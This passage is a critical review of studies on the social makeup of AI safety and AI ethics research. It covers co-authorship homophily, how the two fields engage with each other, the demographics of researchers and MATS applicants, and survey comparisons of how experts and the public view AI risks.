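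In a test on hand-labelled papers, the keywords caught 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers. The test papers came from the same surveys as the keywords, so the keywords probably miss a larger share of papers than the test suggests, especially in ethics.

The keywords also classify each paper by a score, which is its number of safety matches divided by all its matches. A paper that scores 1 is pure safety, one that scores 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. Of the papers, 44.6 per cent were safety, 45.9 per cent ethics and 9.5 per cent mixed. The labels describe vocabulary and can be crude. For example, "validation" is a safety keyword, so a study of gender bias that mentions the validation of its results is classified as mixed.

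Each author's score combines all their papers. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 27 per cent were pure safety, 22 per cent pure ethics and 51 per cent mixed. Researchers do specialise, since 59 per cent would have been mixed if each had drawn two papers at random from the collection, and 81 per cent if each had drawn three. But half of those who publish repeatedly have used the vocabulary of both communities, which is awkward for a paper about a schism.

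The main result concerns homophily, the tendency to work with people of one's own kind. Roytburg and Miller drew a network of the 4,564 authors, with a tie between any two who had written a paper together. Let SS be the number of ties between two safety authors, EE the number between two ethics authors, and SE the number that cross. Then:

- global homophily = (SS + EE) / (SS + EE + SE)
- safety homophily = SS / (SS + SE)
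- ethics homophily = EE / (EE + SE)

Suppose that Ann, Bob and Cara work on safety and have each written with the other two, making three safety ties. Dev and Eve work on ethics and have written together, making one ethics tie. Cara and Dev have also written a paper together, which adds one tie between the communities. Global homophily is 4/5, or 80 per cent, while safety homophily is 3/4 and ethics homophily is 1/2. The global figure is higher than both because the tie between Cara and Dev counts against each community separately but only once in the total.

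The published figures have the same pattern, at 83.1 per cent globally, 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics. They also fit the formulas exactly. For every 100 ties between the two communities, the community figures imply 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics. That makes 491 ties within communities out of 591 in total, or 83.1 per cent.

This exact fit is informative because the formulas have no term for mixed authors, who make up half the network. In the example, the joint paper contains keywords from both lists, so Cara and Dev are strictly mixed authors. If mixed authors formed a third group, only Ann and Bob's tie would join two people from the same community, and homophily would be 20 per cent (or 40 per cent if a tie between two mixed authors counted as a match). If the calculation left mixed authors out, only Ann and Bob's tie would remain, and homophily would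 be 100 per cent.

It would be 100 per cent in the real data too. A pure safety author has no ethics keyword in any paper, a pure ethics author has no safety keyword, and every paper in the collection has at least one keyword, so the two can't have written a paper together. Since the published figure is 83.1 per cent, Roytburg and Miller must have assigned at least some mixed authors to one side. They may have used the majority of an author's keywords, or the category that the language model gave each paper. They don't explain which, and it can't be worked out from their figures. Either way, the 83.1 per cent describes people who lean towards the same community, not people "exclusively focused" on one, as the paper claims.

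### How much of the gap is chance

If the same ties joined safety and ethics authors at random, about 51 per cent would fall within a community, well below the observed homophily of 83.1 per cent. But co-authors share at least one paper, and because that paper helps to label them both, they are more likely to get the same label even if they chose each other without regard to topic. For example, if two communities were of equal size and two co-authors had three papers each, one of them joint and the others drawn at random, labelling by majority would put both authors on the same side 62.5 per cent of the time instead of 50. A fairer test would label each author by the papers written without the other. The communities would probably still look separate, but the gap would be smaller.

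Roytburg and Miller checked their results against two null models, which are randomised versions of the data. One keeps the network and shuffles the labels among authors. The other keeps each author's number of co-authors but changes who those co-authors are. Homophily was significantly higher in the real data than in either model, although neither model removes the effect of shared papers. The paper gives values for comparison on two other measures.

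| Measure | Real network | Labels shuffled | Co-authors changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest safety–ethics paths that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The same for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% | not given |

A path is a chain of co-authors. If Ann has written with Cara and Cara with Dev, then Ann and Dev are two steps apart. About 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the communities run through about 46 people, 1 per cent of the network. With shuffled labels the figure is 52.9 per cent. Most of the shortest paths between any two groups of this size would therefore run through a few prolific authors, and the split between safety and ethics adds about five percentage points. The difference from the other null model is larger, but that model changes everyone's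 co-authors, which also breaks up ordinary research groups, so the difference reflects more than the split.

Roytburg and Miller call the connection extremely fragile because the top 1 per cent of authors carry no paths once the 100 best-connected authors are removed. But removing 100 people almost certainly removes that whole group, and the figure also falls to zero in both null models. Removing 200 authors lowers the share of paths carried by the top 5 per cent from 88.1 to 50.8 per cent in the real network, from 86.4 to 47.5 per cent in the null model with shuffled labels, and from 77.0 to 18.3 per cent in the one with changed co-authors. Roytburg and Miller write that the share declines much faster in the real network than in the null models, but on these numbers it declines more slowly.

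By distance, the gap between the safety and ethics communities is modest. Within five steps, a safety author can reach 16.9 per cent of ethics authors, compared with 21.5 per cent if the labels were random. A safety author can reach 23.6 per cent of other safety authors within five steps, but an ethics author can reach only 15.0 per cent of other ethics authors. On this measure, ethics researchers are therefore closer to the safety community than to one another. At seven steps, the difference between the shares reachable within and across communities is no longer statistically significant.

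The data still show that authors tend to write with people who lean the same way, but the size of this tendency is uncertain. About half of the authors in the network use vocabulary from both communities, and authors are generally rather far apart in the network. The network also leaves out the many authors who had only one paper in the collection, and any joint project that appeared only as a preprint, journal article or technical report. In a survey, Bo and colleagues likewise found that technical researchers collaborate across disciplines less than others do.

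### How the communities treat each other's work

People can influence each other without writing together, so it also matters whether they take up each other's arguments. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways of dealing with the other community. Confrontation means trying to discredit it, and disengagement means ignoring it. Coexistence means including both sets of concerns in one paper or conference without discussing how they relate. Bridging means working on a shared problem while being open about disagreements.

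Confrontation can expose assumptions that insiders no longer notice, and disengagement lets researchers avoid a quarrel and continue their technical work. Coexistence helps a broad coalition deal with regulators together, though problems that involve both fields may go unstudied. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want more bridging, at least for specific problems, but they accept that a forced synthesis could weaken both lines of research.

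To measure how common confrontation, coexistence and bridging are, the researchers collected 1,775 ethics papers (everything from FAccT and AIES) and 1,780 safety papers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engages with the other field and on how far it combines the two. A score of 3 or more counts as high. A paper that scores high only on engagement is classed as confrontation, one that scores high only on combination as coexistence, and one that scores high on both as bridging.

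Of the 3,536 papers with an available text, 95.4 per cent scored low on both measures and so counted as disengaged. Another 72 counted as coexistence, 59 as bridging and 32 as confrontation.

The 95.4 per cent is weaker evidence of disengagement than it seems, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tension, and their scores can't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on training robots to keep their balance has no particular reason to discuss racial bias, but it is put in the same category as one in which the subject was deliberately avoided. Without a comparison, such as how often computer vision papers engage with language research, nobody can tell whether 4.6 per cent is unusually low for neighbouring fields.

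The scoring is also uncertain. When the two researchers first scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model's scores was only moderate for engagement (0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and lower for combination (0.38). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not an independent check.

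The two communities differ in a few fairly clear ways. Twenty-six ethics papers were confrontational, against six safety papers. A confrontational ethics paper might argue that worries about losing control of AI assume abilities that real systems often lack. Safety papers were more likely to mention the other field at all (40 per cent, against 25 per cent of ethics papers) and to bridge the two fields (38 papers, against 21). Most of the mentions were brief, so they are weak evidence that safety researchers take ethics research more seriously than ethics researchers take safety research.

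Where the communities meet, they mostly discuss values. Thirty-one per cent of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning in AI systems, compared with 10 per cent of the disengaged ones. A typical bridging paper is about whose preferences should be used in a safety technique that trains a model on human preferences, while a typical confrontational one questions whether conflicting values can be combined into a single target. A fifth of the disengaged papers were about robustness to errors and attacks, but none of the 59 bridging or 32 confrontational papers were. Yet safeguards from the two fields can interfere with each other. For example, filters against toxic language can make a model less accurate on text about marginalised groups, and measuring how often that happens would require engineers from one community and fairness specialists from the other.

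## Surveys and admissions records on gender, age, discipline and politics

Publication records don't show anyone's age or politics, so researchers studying such traits have to ask people or use forms that people have already filled in.

### Alignment researchers

In spring 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company new to the field, surveyed people who do technical alignment research. It posted a link to the survey on two web forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and promised to donate $40 for each eligible respondent. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that about 125 alignment researchers took part. A companion survey reached about 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment.

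Among the alignment researchers, men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, and most respondents were under 30. About 55 per cent called themselves progressive to some extent, while four of the 125 (3 per cent) called themselves conservative. The remaining 40 per cent or so were neither, and many of them wrote in their own label. Even allowing for chance, conservatives are probably fewer than one in ten of the researchers who would answer such a survey. AE Studio's team thought this political imbalance could become a problem as the community does more policy advocacy.

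Women also seemed less in favour of controlling AI systems than men were, and more in favour of coexisting with them, and the two groups disagreed about whether alignment research requires an engineering background. But with nine men to every woman, the sample of 125 included only 12 or 13 women, so these differences justify little more than running a larger survey.

One reader, who started the form but gave up, doubted that the respondents were typical. He expected a form posted on a forum by a little-known company to attract people who were less involved and valued their time less. He thought they would tend to be junior, often without a full-time post, and that any organisations they led would be small. Berg and colleagues replied that about 80 per cent of the sample had some funding for their research and about 75 per cent had done it for more than a year. Respondents' employers included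 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Berg and colleagues added that $40 for a 15-minute form works out at $160 an hour.

The reply shows that most respondents were real researchers, but not that they were senior. "Funding of some kind" can include a trainee's stipend, one respondent is enough to put a company on the list of employers, and several entries on that list are training programmes. Only about 40 per cent of the sample had been in the field for two years or more, so the survey probably makes the field look younger than it is.

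AE Studio's survey probably doesn't exaggerate how male the field is. Its ratio of nine men to one woman falls between the ratios that MATS, the safety fellowship, reported for winter 2023–24, which were four to one among fellows and twelve to one among mentors. If the forums drew too many beginners, a more senior sample might well include an even smaller share of women, although AE Studio found no clear trend when it divided its respondents by length of experience.

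### Effective altruists

The effective altruism movement overlaps with the safety community and has been surveyed for longer. The think tank Rethink Priorities runs the Effective Altruism Survey, which had 2,078 respondents in 2024. The survey is voluntary and nobody has a list of all effective altruists, so Rethink Priorities can't say how representative the sample is. It suspects that less engaged members are less likely to respond.

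Of those who gave their gender, 69 per cent were men, 26 per cent were women and 5 per cent were non-binary or described themselves in another way. The median age was 31. Seventy per cent placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 12 per cent in the centre, 4.5 per cent on the right and 7 per cent as libertarians. The share of women has varied between 22 and 30 per cent since 2014, with no lasting rise after 2018.

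The number of respondents fell by about 40 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and one reader suggested that left-wing members had left after a series of scandals. Rethink Priorities looked for the 2022 respondents in the 2024 data and failed to find similar shares of each group: 77 per cent of the left, 73 per cent of the centre-left and 74 per cent of the centre. Among those on the left whom it did find, 27 per cent had moved to the centre-left. The change in the movement's politics therefore seems to come more from people shifting their views than from one faction leaving, although the 2024 views of the people it could not find are unknown.

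The larger Effective Altruism Survey also provides a rough test of AE Studio's method of recruiting on forums. AE Studio's sample of 250 effective altruists had about two men for every woman and was about 80 per cent progressive, compared with 2.6 men for every woman and 70 per cent progressive in the larger survey. The results are broadly similar, and errors of this size could not make a balanced field appear to have nine men for every woman. Both surveys could still miss people who ignore online surveys.

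The two communities differ more in gender than in politics. The kind of work people choose may explain part of the gender difference. Among effective altruists, men were more likely than women to plan a career in research, while women were more likely to go into community building, communication or running organisations. AE Studio surveyed only technical researchers, so its gender ratio can't be assumed to hold for everyone who works in AI safety.

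### Applicants to a safety fellowship

Admissions records avoid some of the problems of opt-in surveys, because every applicant has to fill in the form. But applicants to MATS could leave out their gender, and roughly four in ten did. The table combines the gender counts in MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* with the totals in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. "Passed" means an applicant met the mentors' bar. MATS had to use a substitute measure for this in cohorts 7 and 8.

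| Cohort | Completed applications | Gave a gender | Women among them | Women among those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 878 | 517 | 126 (24.4%) | 14 of 47 (29.8%) |
| 8 | 1,454 | 845 | 228 (27.0%) | 12 of 56 (21.4%) |
| 9 | 1,296 | 700 | 205 (29.3%) | 21 of 68 (30.9%) |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 2,210 | 1,373 | 430 (31.3%) | 30 of 107 (28.0%) |

Women's share of applicants rose by seven percentage points over three cohorts, more than chance alone would be likely to produce. Their share of those who passed shows no similar rise, but the numbers are small enough that random variation could hide a real trend.

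In cohort 10, women made up 31.3 per cent of applicants and 28.0 per cent of those who passed. If their share of passes had matched their share of applicants, 33 or 34 women would have passed instead of 30. The pass rate was 8.3 per cent for men (76 of 918) and 7.0 per cent for women (30 of 430). MATS gives a 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well, of 6.7 to 10.2 per cent for men and 4.9 to 9.8 per cent for women.

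These intervals overlap for most of their length. But intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between two groups is statistically significant, so an interval for the difference itself is a better test. In cohort 10, this runs from 4.3 points in favour of men to 1.7 points in favour of women, so the data are consistent with a sizeable disadvantage for women, no difference, or a small advantage.

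Combining the four cohorts narrows the range. In total, 194 of 2,376 men (8.2 per cent) and 77 of 989 women (7.8 per cent) passed, and women did better than men in cohorts 7 and 9. The selection process therefore can't explain much of the gender gap among MATS fellows, most of which already exists among applicants. Similar pass rates don't prove that the process is fair, however, because if the women who applied were stronger on average than the men, they would have faced a higher bar.

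Missing answers are a bigger concern than random variation. In cohort 10, 837 applicants gave no gender, so women could have made up between 19 per cent of all applicants (if none of the 837 was a woman) and 57 per cent (if all were). Neither extreme is plausible, but a modest change in who skips the question could account for part of the rise in women's share since cohort 7.

The analysis is also unsigned, and its commentary doesn't always match its tables. For example, it reports growth in the share of non-binary applicants, but by its own counts the share fell from 2.7 to 1.8 per cent. The counts are a better guide, and they roughly agree with figures that MATS gave in 2024. MATS reported 4.6 male applicants for each woman in winter 2023–24 and 2.6 in summer 2024, which puts women at about 18 and 28 per cent of applicants respectively. Together with the table, these figures suggest a real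 but uneven increase in the share of women.

The gender ratio among applicants may differ from that of the workforce, because most applicants never get a place and the people already in the field entered when fewer women were applying. Applicants' research interests also vary by gender. Among 719 applicants to two earlier cohorts, interpretability leaned most towards men and AI governance leaned most towards women. Counting interpretability researchers could therefore give a very different gender ratio for the field than counting policy staff.

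### What researchers trained in

The survey by Bo and colleagues has the most useful data on disciplines, but the way they recruited partly determined the mix of respondents. They recruited mainly from a conference that deliberately mixes fields, and they looked for more people in fields with too few respondents. To find philosophers, for instance, they wrote to recent authors in the journal *Minds and Machines*. The fairly even mix of technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers is useful for comparing disciplines but poor evidence of how common each one is.

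Of the 93 respondents, 66 worked in universities, 18 in non-profits, 7 in industry and 2 in government. Olson estimates that four American companies alone employ hundreds of safety staff, so industry is badly underrepresented. Sixty-three respondents had a doctorate or were studying for one. The questionnaire had no questions about gender, ethnicity or politics.

The labels also overlap, since 77 of the 93 people identified with more than one research area. The finding that technical researchers collaborate less across fields is based on self-ratings on a five-point scale, though the difference is statistically significant.

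Interviews with 17 of the respondents suggest some reasons. Research with human participants is slow and expensive. One interviewee had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Several junior researchers had supervisors who discouraged such research or did not see its value. The interviewees volunteered and were probably more interested in it than most, so the interviews can't show how common these experiences are.

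Some alignment researchers see the narrowness as a problem. In AE Studio's survey, respondents named psychology, neuroscience, law and philosophy among the subjects they wanted more of, and one complained that computer scientists dominate the field without knowing much about human nature. MATS's records give applicants' level of education but not their subject. In cohort 9, 35 per cent were at bachelor's level, 36 per cent at master's level and 28 per cent at doctoral level. The breakdown for cohort 10 covers only 75 per cent of applicants, so the apparent fall in the doctoral share to 8 per cent may not be real.

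### The wider AI workforce

If few women work anywhere in AI, a shortage of women in AI safety needs no special explanation. Most current figures on the AI workforce come from LinkedIn. According to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026), LinkedIn counted hires from its members' profiles, so the figures leave out people without one. Burleigh (2026) reports in *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills* that women made up 26 per cent of American hires into AI jobs in 2025, compared with half of hires into other jobs.

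For researchers, a better comparison is the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. It uses a database of people who have produced papers, inventions, datasets or models, which covers 21 countries but not China. Women made up 27.7 per cent of these people in the United States and 27.4 per cent in Britain. The highest share was 32.3 per cent, in Saudi Arabia, while Brazil, South Korea and Japan were all below 20 per cent. In almost every country, the share of women has barely changed since 2010.

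| Group | Women | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New hires into AI jobs, United States, 2025 | 26% | Burleigh |
| AI authors and inventors, United States, 2025 | 27.7% | Stanford HAI |
| New doctorates in information and communication technology, average of countries, 2023 | 29% | Stanford HAI |
| MATS applicants who gave a gender, summer 2026 | 31% | MATS |
| Effective Altruism Survey, 2024 | 26% | Rethink Priorities |
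| AE Studio's alignment researchers, 2024 | about 10% | Berg and colleagues |

Men made up a much larger share of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed than of AI researchers in general. Applicants to MATS, however, are about as likely to be women as new doctoral graduates in computing and related subjects are.

Other figures can differ widely without being wrong. A table by the WomenTech Network, an organisation for women in technology, puts women at 22 per cent of the world's AI professionals on LinkedIn in 2018, 30.5 per cent in 2024, and 34.3 per cent of those in the United States in 2025. The rise may reflect changed definitions, and the database of authors and inventors shows no similar increase. The American figure is also well above women's 26 per cent share of new hires. The two figures probably count different jobs, because hiring at that rate would otherwise lower women's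 share of the profession.

Women hold a smaller share of AI roles at AI companies than at other companies, and a smaller share still of senior technical jobs. In data from about 15,000 companies in 27 countries, reported by Carrier Management (2026), women held 27 per cent of AI roles at AI companies and 31 per cent at others. AI companies here are those where at least a tenth of jobs are explicitly AI-related, according to the newsletter The Persistent. Women made up 13 per cent of senior technical executives at these companies. They held 18 per cent of jobs with the title "member of technical staff", which leading AI companies commonly give to their researchers and engineers.

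### Race, class and nationality

Data on ethnicity are much poorer. In the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey, 75 per cent of respondents were White, down from 83 per cent in 2018, and 10 per cent were Asian. A White share of 75 per cent would be unremarkable in many European countries but is far above the share in the world's population. MATS asks applicants about race, but it warns that most of the groups are small and that many answers are missing for cohort 9.

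Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues (2025) note in *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* that companies publish incomplete diversity data, often only after outside pressure, and that American firms are now giving up diversity programmes. The figures they could cite are old. Fewer than 5 per cent of employees at Microsoft, Google and Facebook were Black between 2018 and 2020, compared with 7.2 per cent at Amazon's corporate offices in 2020. These figures cover all staff, including those in sales and law, so the share among AI researchers could be higher or lower.

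In a more recent comparison, Stanford HAI reports that Black, Hispanic and Indigenous people make up a smaller share of computing faculty in the United States and Canada than of American university faculty as a whole. Women of every ethnic group except Asian women are also underrepresented, while Asian men are overrepresented. Because this compares computing with other subjects, it doesn't show any underrepresentation common to all of them.

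There is almost no data on class, and none of these surveys reports what respondents' parents did for a living. A reader of the Effective Altruism Survey asked for questions about income and savings, because a risky career move is easier for people with more money, and Rethink Priorities agreed that the answers would be interesting. The nearest substitute is where respondents went to university. Almost 80 per cent of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the world's top 200, and almost 30 per cent had attended one in the top 25. Some students at these universities come from poor families, so this measures academic prestige better than class.

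Inequality could start earlier, at school. Sixty per cent of American high schools that receive extra federal money for serving low-income families offer a basic computing course, compared with 65 per cent of other high schools. School size matters far more, with 44 per cent of small schools and 91 per cent of large ones offering such a course. Access also varies by ethnicity. Seventy per cent of Native American pupils and 91 per cent of Asian pupils have access, while the figures for Black, Hispanic and White pupils are all between 80 and 82 per cent. The small gap between these last three groups could not by itself produce the shortage of Black and Hispanic people in computing departments.

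Nationality is equally hard to determine, because surveys, like publication records, mostly show where people work. The 91 per cent of Bo and colleagues' respondents who worked in North America or Europe may include many migrants. They may know how AI is affecting the countries they came from, or they may have left too long ago to know.

### Why some groups are scarce

The simplest explanation is that the field recruits from a pool with few members of these groups. On average across countries with data, women earn 22 per cent of bachelor's degrees and 29 per cent of doctorates in information and communication technology. A field that recruited evenly from new doctoral graduates would be about 30 per cent women, close to the share among MATS applicants and AI authors. MATS suggested that interpretability draws heavily on software engineering and physics, which are each about 80 per cent male.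 The expected share of women in some technical work could therefore be as low as 20 per cent.

It would still be twice the share of women among AE Studio's respondents and well over twice the share among MATS's mentors in 2023–24, which was about one in thirteen. The share of women among AI authors and inventors has been flat since 2010, so the gap probably doesn't exist because senior people trained when the pool was more male. Something else must have kept women out of the field or led them to leave, unless the respondents and mentors are too few or too unusual to judge by.

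A proper test would compare the people who apply with those who could have applied. The Royal Society (2025), Britain's academy of sciences, does this for its early-career fellowships. It commissioned a profile of eligible researchers in Britain, and an earlier round of the exercise found that applicants were less diverse in gender and ethnicity than that group. The eligible group for MATS would be harder to define, because the fellowship takes people from several disciplines and career stages. Without such a profile, a share of 31 per cent could mean that women apply in proportion to their share of the eligible group or that many qualified women do not apply.

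Networks are a second explanation. Rethink Priorities thinks effective altruism has many graduates of highly ranked universities at least partly because of where the movement has done its outreach. Admissions data also provide some evidence. MATS (2026) found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation was more strongly linked to selection than any other type of reference. Its link with mentors' later assessments of fellows was modest and mostly disappeared once MATS accounted for the rest of the application. This would be expected if contacts in the field helped applicants more than their ability justified. But the check on later performance used a small sample, and people who work with safety organisations before applying may be better prepared in ways that mentors notice.

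Selection criteria might have a similar effect. In three cohorts, a standard coding test predicted who got into MATS but not how mentors rated them afterwards. MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight. The result is weaker than it looks, because most people with low scores did not get in, and a test will seem useless if only high scorers are compared. If the test really is uninformative, MATS has been turning away capable people because of it, perhaps especially those from disciplines where people don't practise for coding tests.

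Money affects the mix of disciplines more clearly than the mix of genders. One governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that "the safety groups have money and presence" at the conference where most of the respondents were recruited. Funding was also the main obstacle to research with human participants after lack of time. But technical researchers reported it about as much as the others, so it doesn't explain why they do less of this research. An interviewee who reviews grant applications thought funders were becoming more open to sociotechnical research.

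Poor treatment at work could drive people out after they join. Abdulsalam and colleagues collected 796 complete responses from AI professionals between November 2023 and March 2024, mainly through groups such as Women in Machine Learning, Black in AI and Queer in AI. Three in five respondents were women, and people with a bad experience had more reason to take part, so the survey can't measure how common mistreatment is in AI. Comparisons between groups of respondents are somewhat safer. Women gave more unfavourable answers about their workplaces than men did, and people with disabilities gave more than people without. Nearly half of all respondents had experienced microaggressions (small slights linked to a person's group identity), and more than four-fifths of those who had were women or members of another gender minority.

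The link between such treatment and leaving is less certain. About 19 per cent of respondents had thought several times a year or more about leaving their employer because of diversity and inclusion issues. People with disabilities thought about it clearly more often than others, while the difference by gender was small enough to be due to chance. The survey asked about current or recent employers, so it mostly missed people who had already left the field, who would know most about why people leave.

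For alignment in particular, the evidence is anecdotal. Short organised a programme to support women in alignment research, based mainly on interviews with women in alignment and effective altruism. She concluded that some qualified women might consider leaving without support. She also cited studies, which she concedes were few and small, but argues that a lack of research doesn't show a lack of problems. A woman in a theoretical research group told Bo and colleagues that she avoided studies with human participants because she feared that colleagues would see them as women's work and take her less seriously as a theorist. A head count would miss this effect of gender on what she studied.

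Visas are a barrier for researchers from countries without large AI companies, especially since so many jobs are in the United States. According to Stanford HAI, the net flow of AI researchers into the country (arrivals minus departures, as a 12-month average) fell from about 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. India had the largest net loss of the countries covered, at about 17. The data exclude China. They also don't record why researchers moved, so they can't separate the effect of immigration rules from that of better offers elsewhere or fewer vacancies. The figures cover AI as a whole, and safety researchers may find it harder to get a visa than engineers sponsored by a large company, because they often depend on short fellowships and small non-profits.

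## Surveys comparing the views of AI researchers and the public

A group made up mostly of highly educated men in rich countries could still have the same hopes and fears about AI as everyone else. Several teams have tested this by asking people who work on AI and the public similar questions. The two groups generally agree about many of AI's dangers and disagree about its benefits, but the results depend on who counts as working on AI and how the questions are asked.

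### The University College London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the largest survey of AI researchers so far. The team at University College London (UCL) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024 and compared them with 2023 surveys of the British public, chiefly one by the Office for National Statistics (ONS).

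Eighty-seven per cent of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the British public. Nine per cent of researchers and 28 per cent of the public thought the risks were greater. Some of the gap arises because 15 per cent of the public gave neither answer. Among people who took a view, 91 per cent of researchers and 67 per cent of the public thought the benefits at least matched the risks. The groups differed even more on whether AI could do any good. Fewer than 1 per cent of researchers thought it could not have a positive impact on people's lives, while 36 per cent of the public did not expect one.

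The researchers' and the public's views on harms were much closer. When choosing from a list, both groups had the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's next choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact. The UCL team took the list from the Office for National Statistics, so respondents could not choose harms missing from it.

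The groups also hold similar views on the data that companies use to train AI. Among academic researchers, 47 per cent thought companies should need the creator's explicit permission to train on a text or image, as did 43 per cent of researchers in industry and 37 per cent of the British public. But a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5 per cent of researchers. Without those answers, the figures are about 49 per cent for academics, 45 per cent for industry and 49 per cent for the public. The groups differed more on explanations, with researchers less concerned than the public that an AI system should be able to explain its decisions.

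It is uncertain how far these figures apply to other AI researchers. The UCL team collected 43,325 recent preprints from an online repository and emailed 99,516 of their authors. It reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent, based on the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire, but only 5,318 finished it. The analysis covers 4,260 people, about 4 per cent of those invited. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

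The comparison is also between a worldwide sample of researchers and a British sample of the public. The researchers worked in 92 countries, with 25 per cent in the United States, 11 per cent in Britain and 8 per cent in China. The team found no substantial divergence between researchers in Britain and the rest on any major issue, which makes this mismatch less of a concern. But 71 per cent of the researchers had doctorates, while the ONS surveyed people of every level of education. Some of the researchers' optimism might therefore come from being highly educated professionals rather than from working on AI. Comparing them with British graduates would give a better idea of how much.

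### Main worries and probabilities of catastrophe

The UCL team also asked researchers to write down their biggest worry about AI. It sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Malicious use came first, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Existential risk came to 3.4 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the AI safety community's focus on long-term, speculative risks, and conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology.

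The 3.4 per cent figure for existential risk depends on how finely one divides the answers. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4.0 per cent, as were "advanced AI" (2.0), "safety" (1.6) and "disempowerment" (1.0). One respondent in the "disempowerment" category predicted the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which many safety researchers would call an existential risk. Together the five categories cover 12 per cent of answers, or less if some answers fell into more than one. Not every answer in them concerns catastrophe, and combining categories enlarges other worries too. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Existential risk is still a minority concern, but its share may be two or three times the headline figure.

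Catastrophe becomes far more prominent when a survey asks about it directly. In 2023 AI Impacts, an organisation that focuses on existential risk, asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A researcher could answer both this survey and the UCL survey truthfully and seem to have different concerns in each. If she put the probability at 5 per cent and was almost certain that AI would spread misinformation, she would name misinformation in the UCL survey, and readers would not learn that she thinks such a catastrophe possible. Her answer of 5 per cent to AI Impacts would not show that she thinks about misinformation far more often.

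O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers the forecasting question treats them as experts with privileged knowledge of the future. In their view, it hides the diversity and uncertainty of researchers' opinions and excludes people who see the risks in other terms. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, published answers to common questions about its methodology in 2024. The UCL team recommends them as an interesting response about the choices behind both surveys.

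Asking about probabilities is useful because a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster needs some idea of how likely it is, which a ranking of main worries can't provide. Even a small chance of extinction could matter more than the certainty of a lesser harm. But skill in building AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting their effects on the world, and a respondent who has never thought about extinction may write down a small number because the form requires one. I read the AI Impacts answers as evidence that many researchers do not dismiss the possibility of extinction, and the UCL answers as evidence of what researchers worry about.

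People's expectations of AI also shape their answers. Of the UCL respondents, 51 per cent thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, is inevitable. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry for 5 per cent of this group and 1 per cent of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2 per cent and 10 per cent respectively. The researchers answered in mid-2024, and any who have since changed their minds about AGI may have changed their worries too.

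### American experts and the American public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the views of experts and the public in the United States. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The public sample is unusually good because Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 conferences on subjects from engineering to business, policy and ethics. Pew could not weight their answers to represent all American AI experts, because no reliable profile of that group exists.

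| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
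| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |

Experts and the public were about equally worried about false information and bias, and both worried more that government regulation would be too lax than that it would go too far. But the public was much more worried about jobs and human relationships. The UCL result could hide such differences because it compares rankings, and two groups can rank the same harms highest even if one group is far less worried about all of them.

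In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 64 per cent feared job losses from AI, which was the most common fear in every state. In a May 2026 poll reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 69 per cent of Americans expected AI to weaken the bonds between people. Stanford HAI's 2026 index also reports large gaps between experts and the public, but its figures on jobs are the same as Pew's, so they add no independent support.

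Pew's data suggest that recruiting more women as experts would only slightly narrow the gap between experts and the public. Among the experts, 63 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women expected AI to be good for the country. The overall figure was 56 per cent, which implies that about a quarter of the experts were women. If half had been women with the same opinions, the figure would have been about 50 per cent, still nearly three times the public's 17 per cent. Female experts were also three times as likely to be optimistic as American women in general (12 per cent).

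Experts' views also differed by employer. Six in ten university experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those in private companies.

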